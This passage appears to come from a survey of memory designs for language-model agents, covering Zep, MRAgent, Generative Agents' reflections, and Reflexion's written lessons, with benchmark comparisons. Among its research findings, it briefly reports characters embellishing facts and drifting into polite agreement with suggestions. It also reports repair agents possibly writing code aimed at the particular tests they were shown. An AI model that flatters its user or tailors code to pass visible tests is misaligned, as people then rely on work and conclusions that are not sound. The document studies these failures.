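Zep combines three kinds of search. It compares embeddings, looks for matching words, and collects the facts and entities within a few links of certain points in the graph. It then reorders the results using a method the designer chooses. One method ranks facts higher if they come up often in the conversation, which could make a false fact more likely to be retrieved, in much the same way as refreshed recency. The method that needs the most computation has a model compare each result with the query.

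Zep does not use dates to choose which facts to retrieve, an omission that *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises. The prompt shows the dates beside each fact, so the answering model must pick the fact that held at the right time, which weaker models may find difficult. On questions about facts that had changed, Zep raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 78.2% with the full history to 83.3%, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 76.9% to 74.4%. On questions that involved reasoning about time, both models improved, GPT-4o from 45.1% to 62.4% and GPT-4o-mini from 36.5% to 54.1%.

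### Searching in steps

Generative Agents, A-MEM and Zep all run a fixed search based on the query. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (Ji, Li and Hooi, 2026) gives an example where this fails. An agent has to work out what Caroline was doing at the time of one of Nate's video game tournaments. A similarity search returns many entries about tournaments, and following links from those entries doesn't help because nothing connects them to Caroline. The agent first has to find out that the tournament was in July, and then look for what Caroline did that month.

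Their system, MRAgent, stores memories as a graph of cues, tags and contents. A cue is a keyword such as a name, a content is an event or fact, and a tag is a short description of how the two are related. The search goes as follows:

1. The model picks out cues from the question, and the software matches them to cues in the graph.
2. The software lists the tags attached to those cues, and the model chooses the promising ones before reading any contents.
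3. The software fetches the contents behind the chosen tags, and the model discards whatever is irrelevant.
4. If the model needs more evidence, it takes new cues from what it has found and searches again.

Ji and colleagues prove that, with two or more retrievals, a search that adapts to its findings can compute everything a fixed search can, and more. An adaptive search can ignore what it has found and behave like a fixed one, but it can also use one result to choose the next lookup, which a fixed search cannot do. MemGPT's chained lookups relied on this ability. The proof does not show that a given model will choose its lookups well, which only experiments can settle.

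With Gemini 2.5 Flash on LoCoMo, a model judged 84.21% of MRAgent's answers correct, compared with 68.31% for Mem0, the next best system. On LongMemEval, which has longer histories, MRAgent scored 72.95% and the best competitor 54.92%. The score rose to 86.76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched memories that Gemini had built, so a good part of the remaining error came from how Gemini searched and answered rather than from what it had stored. Ji and colleagues did not test Zep.

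In the same experiments, A-MEM did not always beat a plain similarity search. With Gemini, it scored 55.97% on LoCoMo, below the plain search's 61.30%. With Claude, it scored 68.45%, above the plain search's 61.10%. This may be because A-MEM relies on the model to write good descriptions and links, which a stronger model does better.

MRAgent does most of the work of connecting memories when a question arrives. It used 118,000 tokens per LongMemEval sample, including building the memory, while A-MEM used 632,000. But questions that need many steps take longer to answer. MRAgent also does not update or merge its memories, so a user's old and new travel preferences would both stay in the graph.

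Extra reasoning doesn't always improve a search. In *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) added a planning step to a system called SimpleMem, which raised the share of the needed evidence it found from 86.4% to 90.6%. Adding a step to reflect on the results as well lowered the share to 88.6%.

### How the methods compare

Zhou and colleagues tested twelve memory systems on eleven datasets, and no system came first on all of them. Zep led on LongMemEval, with 48.0% of its answers judged correct. On a set of database tasks, where the order of earlier operations matters, keeping the full history in the prompt gave the most exact matches.

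On LoCoMo, the F1 of plain similarity search fell from 37.1 to 7.4 as the evidence moved further back in the conversation. A-MEM was much better at finding distant evidence, and overall the evidence was among its first ten results 85.9% of the time. Dates helped with facts that had changed. On LongMemEval's questions about updates, 44.4% of answers from Zep, which uses dates, contained the correct text, compared with 26.7% for A-MEM and 20.0% for plain similarity search.

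Zep was also the slowest of the systems that Zhou and colleagues timed, averaging 155.1 seconds per query, compared with 17.9 for A-MEM and 3.67 for LightMem, a simpler system. These figures include the time spent building the memory, which is why Zep's is so much higher than the 2.6 seconds that Rasmussen and colleagues reported for a response. A customer service agent that answers many questions from one store could spread the building time across them, while an assistant that stores a lot and rarely looks anything up would waste most of it.

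Comparisons can also mislead if one system puts far more text into the prompt than another. Sheverev and colleagues tested memory systems on questions about 81 scientific papers. Graphiti, the graph engine behind Zep, came first when there was no limit on how much text it could return, but it returned about 2.6 million characters per question because it included whole papers. With a limit of about 30,000 characters, Graphiti's extracted facts and entities scored 5.27 out of 10, while plain similarity search over the original text scored 7.25. That gap is about twice the smallest difference the judging model could reliably detect. The result is weaker evidence about chat assistants, because Rasmussen and colleagues designed Zep's extraction around short messages and these papers were about 20,000 tokens each.

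On a second collection, of 252 papers about language-model design, the largest improvement came from adding keyword search to similarity search. Those papers contain many names of models and software components, which embeddings can confuse but keyword search matches exactly. An assistant faces the same problem with surnames, file names and error codes. Keyword search is easy to add, so combining it with similarity search over the original messages makes a sensible baseline. Designers should check that a graph or a set of linked notes beats this baseline with the same amount of text in the prompt.

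## Drawing general conclusions from stored observations

Some questions can't be answered from any single entry, however well the software ranks the entries. Park and colleagues give the example of Klaus Mueller, a sociology student in their simulated town. When a user asked him to choose one person he knew to spend an hour with, Klaus had only observations to go on and picked Wolfgang, his college dorm neighbour, because he had met Wolfgang most often. But the two only ever saw each other in passing. Klaus spent hours on a research project and Maria Lopez was working hard on her own in another field, but no observation stated that they had this in common.

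A reflection can state it. With reflections in the store, Klaus chose Maria.

### How the software produces a reflection

The software adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a round of reflection when the total passes 150. That takes about 50 events with an average rating of 3, but only 16 with the top rating of 10. In practice, the characters reflected two or three times a day.

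Each round goes as follows:

1. The software shows the model the character's 100 latest entries and asks for the three most salient high-level questions they could answer. For Klaus, the model might ask what topic he is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria is.
2. The software uses each question as a search query and retrieves entries with its usual score. The results can include earlier reflections.
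3. The model reads the retrieved entries as a numbered list and infers five insights. The prompt asks it to name the entries behind each one, in the format "insight (because of 1, 5, 3)".
4. The software stores each insight as a reflection, with pointers to the entries it cites.

In one round, the model concluded that Klaus was dedicated to his research on gentrification, and cited entries 1, 2, 8 and 15. Entry 2, that he "enjoys reading a book on gentrification", was a reflection from an earlier round. An observation in the same example records only that Klaus is reading such a book, so the model presumably inferred the enjoyment. Park and colleagues draw the result as a tree, with observations at the bottom and more abstract conclusions further up.

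*The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023) treats reflection as two summaries. The model first condenses 100 entries into three questions and then writes a summary with citations. A subject that none of the questions touches gets no reflection in that round. If an assistant used this design, all three questions could easily be about the job search a user mentions every day, and none about her one remark on her sister's peanut allergy.

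Plans go into the same store. Without them, a model asked what Klaus should do at a given moment sends him to lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. The model therefore drafts a plan for each day in five to eight parts, then breaks these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes.

### The interview study

Park and colleagues tested the design by interviewing the characters after two days of game time. They wrote 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to events and reflections. Each of 100 raters watched a replay of one character's life and could read its entire memory stream. The raters then ranked five different answers to one question of each type, from most to least believable.

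Four of the answers came from versions of the design that could use different amounts of the memory. The fifth came from a crowdworker who had watched the replay, looked through the memory stream and answered in character. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into TrueSkill ratings, which extend the Elo system used in chess to contests with more than two players. Two versions with equal ratings would each win about half of the comparisons between them.

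| Source of the answers | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

Assuming TrueSkill's standard settings, a rater would prefer the full design to the version without reflections about 69% of the time, and to the version without any memory about 93% of the time. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memory. Park and colleagues describe the gap between the top and bottom versions as eight standard deviations, but this makes it sound larger than it is, because TrueSkill's standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating rather than how much the answers vary. That uncertainty shrinks as more comparisons come in.

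Without reflections, Maria couldn't suggest a birthday present for Wolfgang. She said she didn't know what he liked, although they had talked many times. With reflections, she suggested books or software for composing music, because he was interested in mathematical music composition. Reflection should help with questions like this, and they made up one of the five question types, so the drop of 3 points without reflections depends partly on the choice of questions.

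The study also tested only how the characters answered, not how they would have lived without reflection. Every version drew on memories that the characters had gathered over the two days under the full design, so even the version without reflections had observations of conversations that reflections had helped to shape. Park and colleagues chose this because separate simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare, and they argue that it makes the measured differences conservative. That is plausible, but they did not run a town without reflection to check. Du writes that removing reflection made the characters' behaviour degenerate within 48 simulated hours, but the study did not test this.

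### Believable answers and accurate ones

The raters judged believability, and a believable answer can be false. An invented detail might make an answer more convincing if it suits the character. The crowdworkers had the facts in front of them but ranked below three of the four versions of the design. Park and colleagues did not intend the crowdworkers' answers to show the best people could do, and some crowdworkers may have put in little effort. Even so, their low rank suggests that the raters were responding to something besides accuracy, perhaps detail or fluency.

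Klaus's answers illustrate the problem. In a sample interview that Park and colleagues print in full, he says that of the people he has talked to recently, he would like to spend time with Ayesha Khan, because they discussed their research projects. This is as believable as choosing Maria. He also says that Wolfgang has been helping him with his research paper and that they have talked about it several times, but in the earlier example the two met only in passing. The two accounts may come from different runs of the simulation. If they come from the same run, at least one is wrong, and a rater who saw only one would have little reason to doubt it.

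Believability is a sensible goal for a game character but a weaker guide when a simulation is supposed to represent real people. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations of social behaviour and found that many relied only on subjective judgments of believability. They point out that the correct action for a simulated character is often unclear, since checking it would require a comparison with the specific person the character represents. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) adds that evidence that an agent is believable does not validate the whole simulation.

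Later work by the same lead author, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), made that comparison with real people. The researchers used interviews and survey answers to build simulations of more than 1,000 people in the United States. They compared each simulation's behaviour with the person's own answers, and had participants repeat the surveys two weeks later to measure how consistent those answers were. According to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), agents based on the interviews matched participants' General Social Survey answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own. An assistant's memory needs this kind of test because its user cares whether an entry about her is true, not whether it sounds like her.

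### Two days in the town

Park and colleagues also let all 25 characters interact for two game days, which took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. At the start, only Isabella knew about her Valentine's Day party and only Sam knew that he was running for mayor. By the end, 13 characters (52%) knew about the party and eight (32%) knew about Sam's candidacy.

These figures are more trustworthy than a simple count of who said yes, because Park and colleagues searched the memory stream for every character who claimed to know the news and each time found the conversation in which the character had heard it. They also checked the characters' answers about whether they knew one another. Of 453 answers, six (1.3%) were hallucinated, meaning that the character claimed an acquaintance the memory stream did not support. The share of the 300 possible pairs who knew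 each other rose from 0.167 (about 50 pairs) to 0.74 (222 pairs).

The check could not detect when a character had heard the news but failed to retrieve it. Such a character would count as not knowing, as could have happened with Rajiv and the election. The check also covered only simple facts, such as whether there was a party. Nobody checked the reflections in the same way, which would have been harder because no single conversation could establish whether Klaus is dedicated to his research.

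Not every character who knew about the party attended. Isabella invited twelve characters, and five came. Three of the other seven said they had conflicts, including Rajiv, who was busy preparing an exhibition. The remaining four said they were interested but made no plan to go that day, even though the invitation was in their memories and they could evidently retrieve it.

The party is still an impressive result, since Park and colleagues gave Isabella only the intention to hold it. But the town was a favourable setting for memory, because the game's software told the characters what was around them. If a character recorded that a refrigerator was empty, this was almost certainly true. An assistant has to infer most of what it stores from conversation, so it can store errors from the start.

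### Embellished memories

When retrieval failed, the characters usually said they didn't know, and they rarely made up a whole experience. More often, they added false details to something true, which Park and colleagues call embellishment. When asked, Isabella correctly confirmed that Sam was running for mayor, but she added that "he's going to make an announcement tomorrow", which the two had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*. An eighteenth-century economist of the same name wrote that book, and the model had learned about him in training.

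Both additions appeared in interviews, but a similar remark in a conversation between two characters could spread. Suppose Isabella falsely tells Tom that Sam will make an announcement tomorrow. The software stores the conversation in Tom's memory stream as an accurate record of what she said. In the next round of reflection, the model might conclude that Sam's campaign is about to enter a new phase and cite the conversation. Anyone who checked the cited conversation would find a real entry that supports this false conclusion.

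Reflections about a character's own personality can also drift. Other characters suggested that Isabella's party include a Shakespeare reading or a networking event for professionals. These ideas did not suit her interests, but she rarely said no, probably because model makers train language models to be cooperative. Over time her interests changed to match the suggestions. When asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. An assistant that agrees with its user out of politeness and then draws conclusions from the conversation could base those conclusions on its own polite agreement.

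### What the citations secure

A developer who doubts that Klaus is dedicated to his research can follow the reflection's pointers to the four entries it cites, and if one of those is also a reflection, follow its pointers in turn. If an observation later proves false, the developer can also use the pointers to find the conclusions that rest on it. Some memory systems of 2026 use links like these to correct or withdraw entries, but Park and colleagues describe no such step.

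Traceability takes extra work that a developer can easily leave out. LangChain's experimental version of the design uses the same prompt, with its request for numbered evidence, but has only a "TODO" note in place of the code for storing the links. A stored reflection may therefore end in "(because of 1, 5, 3)", but those numbers refer to a list that existed only in one prompt, so nobody can look up the sources.

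Even with working pointers, Generative Agents does not check that a conclusion follows from the entries it cites. Klaus's entries about writing a paper, reading a book and talking to a librarian would also fit a student who has a deadline and little interest in the subject. The wording of the question makes a mistake more likely, because asking what topic Klaus is passionate about presupposes that he is passionate about something. The system then retrieves the entries most similar to that idea and does not search for entries that count against the conclusion.

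The same thing can happen in an assistant. Suppose the store holds three true entries:

1. User asked for a cake recipe without nuts.
2. User asked which snack bars contain peanuts.
3. User returned a box of peanut brittle.

Suppose a model generates the conclusion "User is allergic to peanuts (because of 1, 2, 3)", where the numbers refer to stored entries. All three citations are correct, but the user did the things those entries describe for her sister. If a fourth entry records that the user ate satay with peanut sauce, the model can leave it uncited.

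Building reflections on other reflections adds to the risk of error. If a conclusion depends on three earlier ones and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 73%, assuming their errors are independent. The conclusions at the top of the tree are the most general and probably apply to the most situations, but they are also the furthest from anything the character observed.

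*Memory Is a Derivation* measured how often a memory goes beyond its sources. It examined 400 memories that two systems had written from two sets of conversations, along with the passages the systems had cited. The cited passages did not fully support 42.5% of the memories in one set and 51% in the other. In about 60% of these cases, a wider search of the earlier conversation found the missing support, so the memory was sound and only the citations were incomplete. The remaining cases made up 17% to 21% of all the memories. The search may have missed support for some of these, but others clearly went beyond the conversation. For example, one person hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends, but the stored memory was that she was building the academy with their support.

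When three language models decided which memories to admit to the store, they let in between 59% and 90% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and method. In a separate test, Gemma-4-31B caught none of the invented connections between facts when it checked each fact in a memory separately, but it caught 94% when it judged the memory as a whole. For example, in "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", the move and the job may both be real even though the conversation never gave the job as the reason. Reflections are full of such connections, so checking only their individual facts would probably miss the most important errors. Judging the memory as a whole is not dependable either, since Qwen3-30B caught only 61% of the invented connections that way.

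Du recommends storing a reflection only if the agent cites enough evidence for it. To record that an online service is unreliable, for example, an agent might have to cite three specific failures. Generative Agents already prompts the model for citations, but it doesn't reject conclusions that have too little evidence. Du's rule should prevent the most careless generalisations, and it gives a human reviewer something to check. But Du acknowledges that the cited evidence may be unrepresentative. Three failures mean little if the agent has called the service 300 times, or if all three happened during the same outage. A better rule would also require the agent to report how often the service had worked.

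A false conclusion can also prevent the agent from finding the evidence against it. If the agent records that a working service is unreliable, it stops calling the service and never sees that it works. Du suggests checking reflections against outside facts where possible, lowering confidence in those that nothing has confirmed, and letting them expire after a set time. An agent that writes a lesson after a failed task can at least retry the task and see whether it succeeds, but it has no such test for a reflection on what a person is like, so it could keep acting on that reflection for a long time.

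Citations are more useful if the agent can follow them. In Generative Agents, the pointers stay in the store and the characters act only on the text of the reflection. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, gave an agent short insights from past tasks and let it open the record behind any insight that was vague, came from a failed attempt or conflicted with another. It scored 3.2 percentage points higher on average than an agent with the same insights but no records. It also failed 4.5% of the tasks that it could normally do without memory, compared with 6.5% for the other agent. The improvement is modest, and it cannot be credited to the links alone because the agent also had instructions to look things up. Following the links from the peanut entry would help only if the original messages mentioned the sister.

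## Turning failed attempts into written lessons

In Reflexion, a design by Shinn and colleagues, an agent writes itself a lesson after it fails a task. The design depends on the agent being able to attempt the same task again.

### How Reflexion works

Reflexion divides the work between three components. The actor is a language model that attempts the task. The evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded, and can be a model, a fixed rule or a set of tests. The lesson writer is a language model that explains failures. One round goes as follows:

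1. The actor attempts the task, and the software records its actions and their results. This record is the trajectory.
2. The evaluator scores the trajectory, often with nothing more than a pass or a fail.
3. After a fail, the lesson writer reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a short text on what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The software stores the text, resets the task to its starting point and runs the actor again with the stored lessons in its prompt.

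The loop stops when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. Reflexion keeps only the latest one to three lessons, so they all fit in the prompt and don't need to be scored for retrieval. Each lesson concerns a single task, whereas later systems merge lessons and reuse them on new tasks.

Shinn and colleagues call this "verbal reinforcement". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that actions that led to a reward become more likely, whereas Reflexion changes only the prompt. A bare "fail" after thirty actions doesn't identify the action at fault, a difficulty known as credit assignment, so the lesson writer has to infer the cause from the trajectory. It can then recommend a specific change, such as going to a different desk, but it may have inferred the wrong cause.

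### The results of 2023

ALFWorld is a text game of household tasks, such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. The game signals only when a task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues ended an attempt and counted it as failed if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. Using written lessons from its failed attempts, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of retries. An agent that retried without lessons stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished 22 percentage points lower.

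HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy on 100 of them from 39% to 51% when the model had to search for the articles, and from 68% to 80% when the prompt included the relevant text. But the software decided whether to retry by comparing each answer with the dataset's correct answer, which an agent in ordinary use would not have.

That signal can reveal the answer. In one example, the question is whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been in more bands. The agent answers Doherty, and the software marks this incorrect. On the retry, the agent counts seven bands for each man but still concludes that Craig has been in more.

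*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) illustrates how much self-correction depends on feedback about whether an answer is correct. On one benchmark, GPT-3.5 scored 75.8% on its first try. Self-correction raised this to 89.7% if the correct answers were used to decide when to stop. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, one round lowered the first-try score to 38.1%.

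For programming tasks, the model wrote up to six unit tests, which are short checks that a function gives the right output for a given input. It retried until its code passed them. The baseline was a single attempt by GPT-4.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest problems) | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
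| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode, hard problems | 7.5% | 15.0% |

Reflexion became famous for its HumanEval result in Python. The relative gain was larger on LeetCode, where the score doubled, but that set had only 40 problems, and the number solved rose from three to six.

### When the evaluator is wrong

Shinn and colleagues attribute the lower score on MBPP in Python to the tests the agent writes for itself. Of the MBPP programs that passed these tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. When a wrong program passes, the loop ends and the agent submits it.

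This explains why Reflexion gained little on MBPP, but not why it lost ground. When a wrong first program passes its tests, the agent submits it, as it would have without Reflexion. To score below the baseline, the agent has to replace correct programs with wrong ones. This can happen when faulty tests reject correct programs, and 59% of the MBPP programs that failed their tests were in fact correct. In those cases the agent writes a lesson about a mistake it didn't make. Shinn and colleagues still prefer tests that fail correct code to tests that pass wrong code, because the agent may notice the faulty test and keep its program unchanged. Part of the three-point drop may also be chance variation between runs.

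They also removed parts of the design on the 50 Rust problems:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Lessons without tests | 52% |
| Tests without lessons | 60% |
| Tests and lessons | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell when its code was right, so it kept editing and broke programs that already worked. With tests but no lessons, it saw the errors but did no better than a single attempt. These results suggest that the agent needs both tests and lessons, although each eight-point gap represents only four problems.

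Reflexion failed on WebShop, a simulated online store in which the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a request. Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment after four attempts per task because the agent was not improving and its lessons were unhelpful. They concluded that Reflexion struggles with tasks that require a lot of varied exploration. Reflexion also did not help a weaker model, starchat-beta, which scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without it.

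Reflexion's results still vary by task and model when it is run with newer models. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, tested it with two open-weight models. On ALFWorld, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 61% to 92%. On WebShop, it raised that model's score only from 46.0 to 48.2, and it lowered the smaller Qwen2.5-14B's score from 41.8 to 25.2.

Small coding models can do worse when shown their own failed program than when they start again. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all far smaller than GPT-4. When the two smallest models were given their failed program and a placebo in place of real feedback, their pass rate was 6 to 7 percentage points lower than with a fresh attempt. Real feedback was no better than the placebo at any size.

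### A lesson that helped although its diagnosis was wrong

One ALFWorld case that Shinn and colleagues print shows what a lesson can get right and wrong. The task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first attempt:

1. After searching the drawers, the agent goes to desk 1, which has both a mug and a desk lamp on it, and picks up the mug.
2. It then plans to look for a lamp, although there is one in front of it. It tries to go to desk 1 and the game replies "Nothing happens", presumably because it is already there.
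3. It goes to desk 2, where there is no lamp, but states that it has found one. It tries twice to use the lamp, nothing happens, and the attempt fails.

In its lesson, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It adds that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it will go there next time.

The agent had walked away from the lamp and tried to use it from another desk, so the order of the search was almost certainly not the problem. On its second attempt, it goes to desk 1, picks up the mug and then turns on the lamp. It succeeds without following its own advice about the order. The useful part of the lesson was the lamp's location, and the mug happened to be next to it. The paper's caption nevertheless presents the agent's diagnosis as correct.

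The success on the second attempt is therefore weak evidence for the diagnosis. The mistake does no harm in the same room, but if the lamp and the mug were far apart, an agent that looked for the lamp first could still walk away with the mug and try to use the lamp from across the room.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, measured how often models diagnose failures correctly. They collected 1,821 recorded attempts at six kinds of task. AI annotators marked the failures that mattered, and human experts settled the annotators' disagreements. The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B whether each attempt contained a failure, at which steps, and what caused it. Both models answered the first question correctly about 94% of the time, but got all three right for fewer than 30% of the attempts, most often because they misdiagnosed the cause.

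Huang and colleagues also checked whether agents later avoided the same type of mistake. For errors confined to a single step, agents avoided it 48.5% of the time when all three answers had been right and 37.3% otherwise. Based on the paper's counts, the rate was about 21% when the model had found the right steps but given the wrong cause. These are associations, and some failures may be easier both to diagnose and to avoid. Still, they suggest that a lesson with a plausible but wrong cause can be worse than a vague one. The mug lesson happened to include a correct location as well.

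### Lessons compared with simply trying again

A model's output varies from run to run, so a second attempt sometimes succeeds without any lesson. *Are Retrials All You Need?* (2025) found that simpler prompting methods often beat Reflexion on reasoning tasks when they could also retry.

The comparison is closer on tasks where an agent acts. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to six attempts at each task, either with Reflexion's lessons or with nothing carried over. Both versions shared the same first attempt. MiniWoB consists of small tasks on web pages.

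| Benchmark and model | Plain retry | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% |

The 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano is too large to be due to chance, and it came on the benchmark where the original Reflexion failed. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, lessons lowered the success rate on both benchmarks.

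Bai and colleagues also retested two of the original benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini. The agent finished at 76.1% with lessons and 74.6% without on ALFWorld, and at 49% with lessons and 50% without on HotpotQA. Retries without lessons had raised the HotpotQA score from 36% to that 50%, whereas Shinn and colleagues reported that their baselines never solved a question on a retry. In another setup, some of the improvement they credited to lessons might therefore come from retrying alone.

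On ALFWorld, the agent solved a similar number of tasks with and without lessons, but it solved 15 only with them and 13 only without them. Lessons made the agent much less likely to repeat a failed sequence of actions exactly, and no exact repeat ever succeeded. But a lesson also commits the agent to one explanation. In a WebShop case, the agent with a lesson failed all six attempts, while the agent without one tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. Success on ALFWorld reached 81.3%, the highest in the experiment, when the software hid the lessons from the actor on a random quarter of the later attempts, though the advantage over always showing them could be chance.

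How much a lesson helps depends partly on how specific the evaluator's feedback is. In *DecompGym* (2026), agents design algorithms that break large optimisation problems into smaller ones. After 119 failed first attempts, agents succeeded 94 times when they retried once with a lesson and 67 times when they made one fresh attempt instead. Lessons helped most when the feedback named the defect, such as an unproven claim that a solution was optimal. After rejections of that kind, 42 of 44 retries with a lesson passed the check, compared with 40 of 101 fresh attempts. When GPT-6 Luna, one of the models tested, failed, it was usually told that its result had missed the target. Within three attempts, it solved 75 of 81 problems with lessons and 76 without. When agents were allowed ten attempts, the total lead of lessons over fresh attempts shrank from 27 problems to seven.

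A lesson also has to be worth more than the trajectory it summarises. On HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues found that adding a lesson gave 8 percentage points more than showing the agent its last trajectory. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, did not find such an advantage in a test on real bugs in Python projects. They took 181 failed repairs by GPT-5.4 mini and retried each in five ways:

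| Added to the prompt of the retry | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% |
| Shortened transcript of the failed attempt | 39.2% |
| Lesson written from that transcript | 37.2% |
| Test failures extracted by a program | 35.4% |
| Lesson and extracted failures | 39.8% |

None of the gains over a plain retry was statistically significant. The lesson scored 1.7 points lower than the transcript, with a margin of error from about 9 points worse to 5 points better, and added about twice as much to the cost. A smaller repeat with the full GPT-5.4 also showed no advantage for the lesson.

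In 92.8% of cases, the lessons named a file that the real fix changed, and only 3.9% of lessons mentioned a test or error that was absent from the record. But retries succeeded about as often when the first file in the lesson was right (37.6%) as when it was wrong (34.8%). Nobody checked whether the lessons' explanations of the bugs were correct. The main visible effect of memory was that the agent gave up less often. It ended 31% of plain retries without changing any code, compared with 14% of retries with the transcript.

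The lesson had one possible advantage over the transcript. Among successful retries, 11 of the 71 that used the transcript failed other tests in the project, compared with 3 of the 67 that used a lesson. Ye and colleagues suggest that seeing the raw test output may lead an agent to write code aimed at those particular tests. The numbers are small, and the researchers added this check after seeing the main results. Whether a retry succeeded depended much more on the bug than on the memory, since 63 of the 181 failures stayed unsolved under all five conditions.

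### Memory confabulation

A false lesson can do more damage when it carries over from one attempt to the next. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) uses the term "memory confabulation" for cases where an agent writes and stores a false account, then retrieves it and acts on it over several attempts, although the task description contradicts it each time.

They looked for it in published logs of Reflexion on the 134 ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to 15 attempts per task. Lessons that no longer change are a warning sign, so they calculated a repetition rate for each task:

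repetition rate = lessons that nearly copy an earlier one / (number of lessons − 1)

A near-copy is a lesson whose text is at least 0.85 similar to an earlier one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The near-copy rate leaves out the first lesson, which has no earlier one to copy, so if an agent writes five lessons and three are near-copies, the rate is 3/4, or 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call a task's memory "frozen" when the rate is 0.5 or more.

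The agent needed at least one lesson on 50 tasks, and its memory froze on 16 of them. Those 16 took an average of 7.6 attempts, compared with 1.5 for the others. None of the 121 lessons it wrote for them named the object the task was about. In the worst case, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. It wrote 14 lessons about a tomato and a microwave, although the game stated the right task at the start of every attempt.

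Dixit and colleagues blame feedback that consists only of pass or fail. When the feedback doesn't show which step went wrong, the model makes up a plausible cause. Memory froze on 82% of the WebShop tasks they examined and on 17% of the HumanEval problems, where unit tests report the exact check that failed. The benchmarks differ in many other ways, but *DecompGym* also supports this explanation.

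An agent could repeat lessons and make slow progress simply because a task is hard. To separate the effect of memory from the difficulty of the tasks, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again and wiped the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, whereas the logs show 7 and 8 attempts with its memory. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, and the researchers conclude that the model could not have solved these whatever its memory held. The direct evidence that false lessons did harm therefore comes from two tasks.

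#### How far the findings reach

GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and the tomato error may be rare today. When Dixit and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini, all 142 lessons named the right object, but the agent still solved only 2 of the 16 tasks. It also made a new kind of mistake on one task, where it wrote its lessons as numbered plans and then entered lines from them as game actions, which the game rejected.

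The study also uses a narrow definition of a false lesson, counting a lesson as confabulated if it does not name the object in the task. Shinn and colleagues' mug lesson passes this test because it mentions the mug, although its diagnosis is wrong. On the same task, "Go to the lamp before you try to use it" would count as confabulated, although it is true and would have helped. The definition catches an agent that is pursuing the wrong task, but it is a poor guide to whether a diagnosis is right.

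Some of the figures conflict. According to the text, Reflexion solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but the table lists many values below ten for the attempts needed with the original memory. Those values may be counts of lessons instead, since they add up to 121, the total number of lessons. If they are attempts, the agent solved ten of the 14 supposedly impossible tasks within ten attempts while using its false lessons, and it would be hard to argue that the model lacked the ability. For HotpotQA, the table gives 0.059 as the repetition rate, while the text treats the same number as the share of wrong answers that the agent corrected.

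The result of 0 out of 121 is also surprisingly extreme. Dixit and colleagues took each task's object from the name of its game file and compared it with lessons from the logs. If the numbering of the files and the logs did not match, the lessons would appear to be about the wrong objects, and the paper describes no check for this. The test should be repeated on fresh runs before anyone relies on the exact figure.

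### Giving the lesson writer facts about the failure

To fix this, Dixit and colleagues had a program find the failures before the model wrote its lesson. The program searches the agent's trajectory for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" or that the agent repeated in a loop. It puts these into the model's prompt, along with the task description and an instruction not to invent another interpretation.

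With this change, 134 of 156 lessons (86%) named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the new prompt also repeats the task on a separate line and includes an instruction to name exact objects. These additions alone could explain much of the rise in correct naming, whether or not the extracted failures helped.

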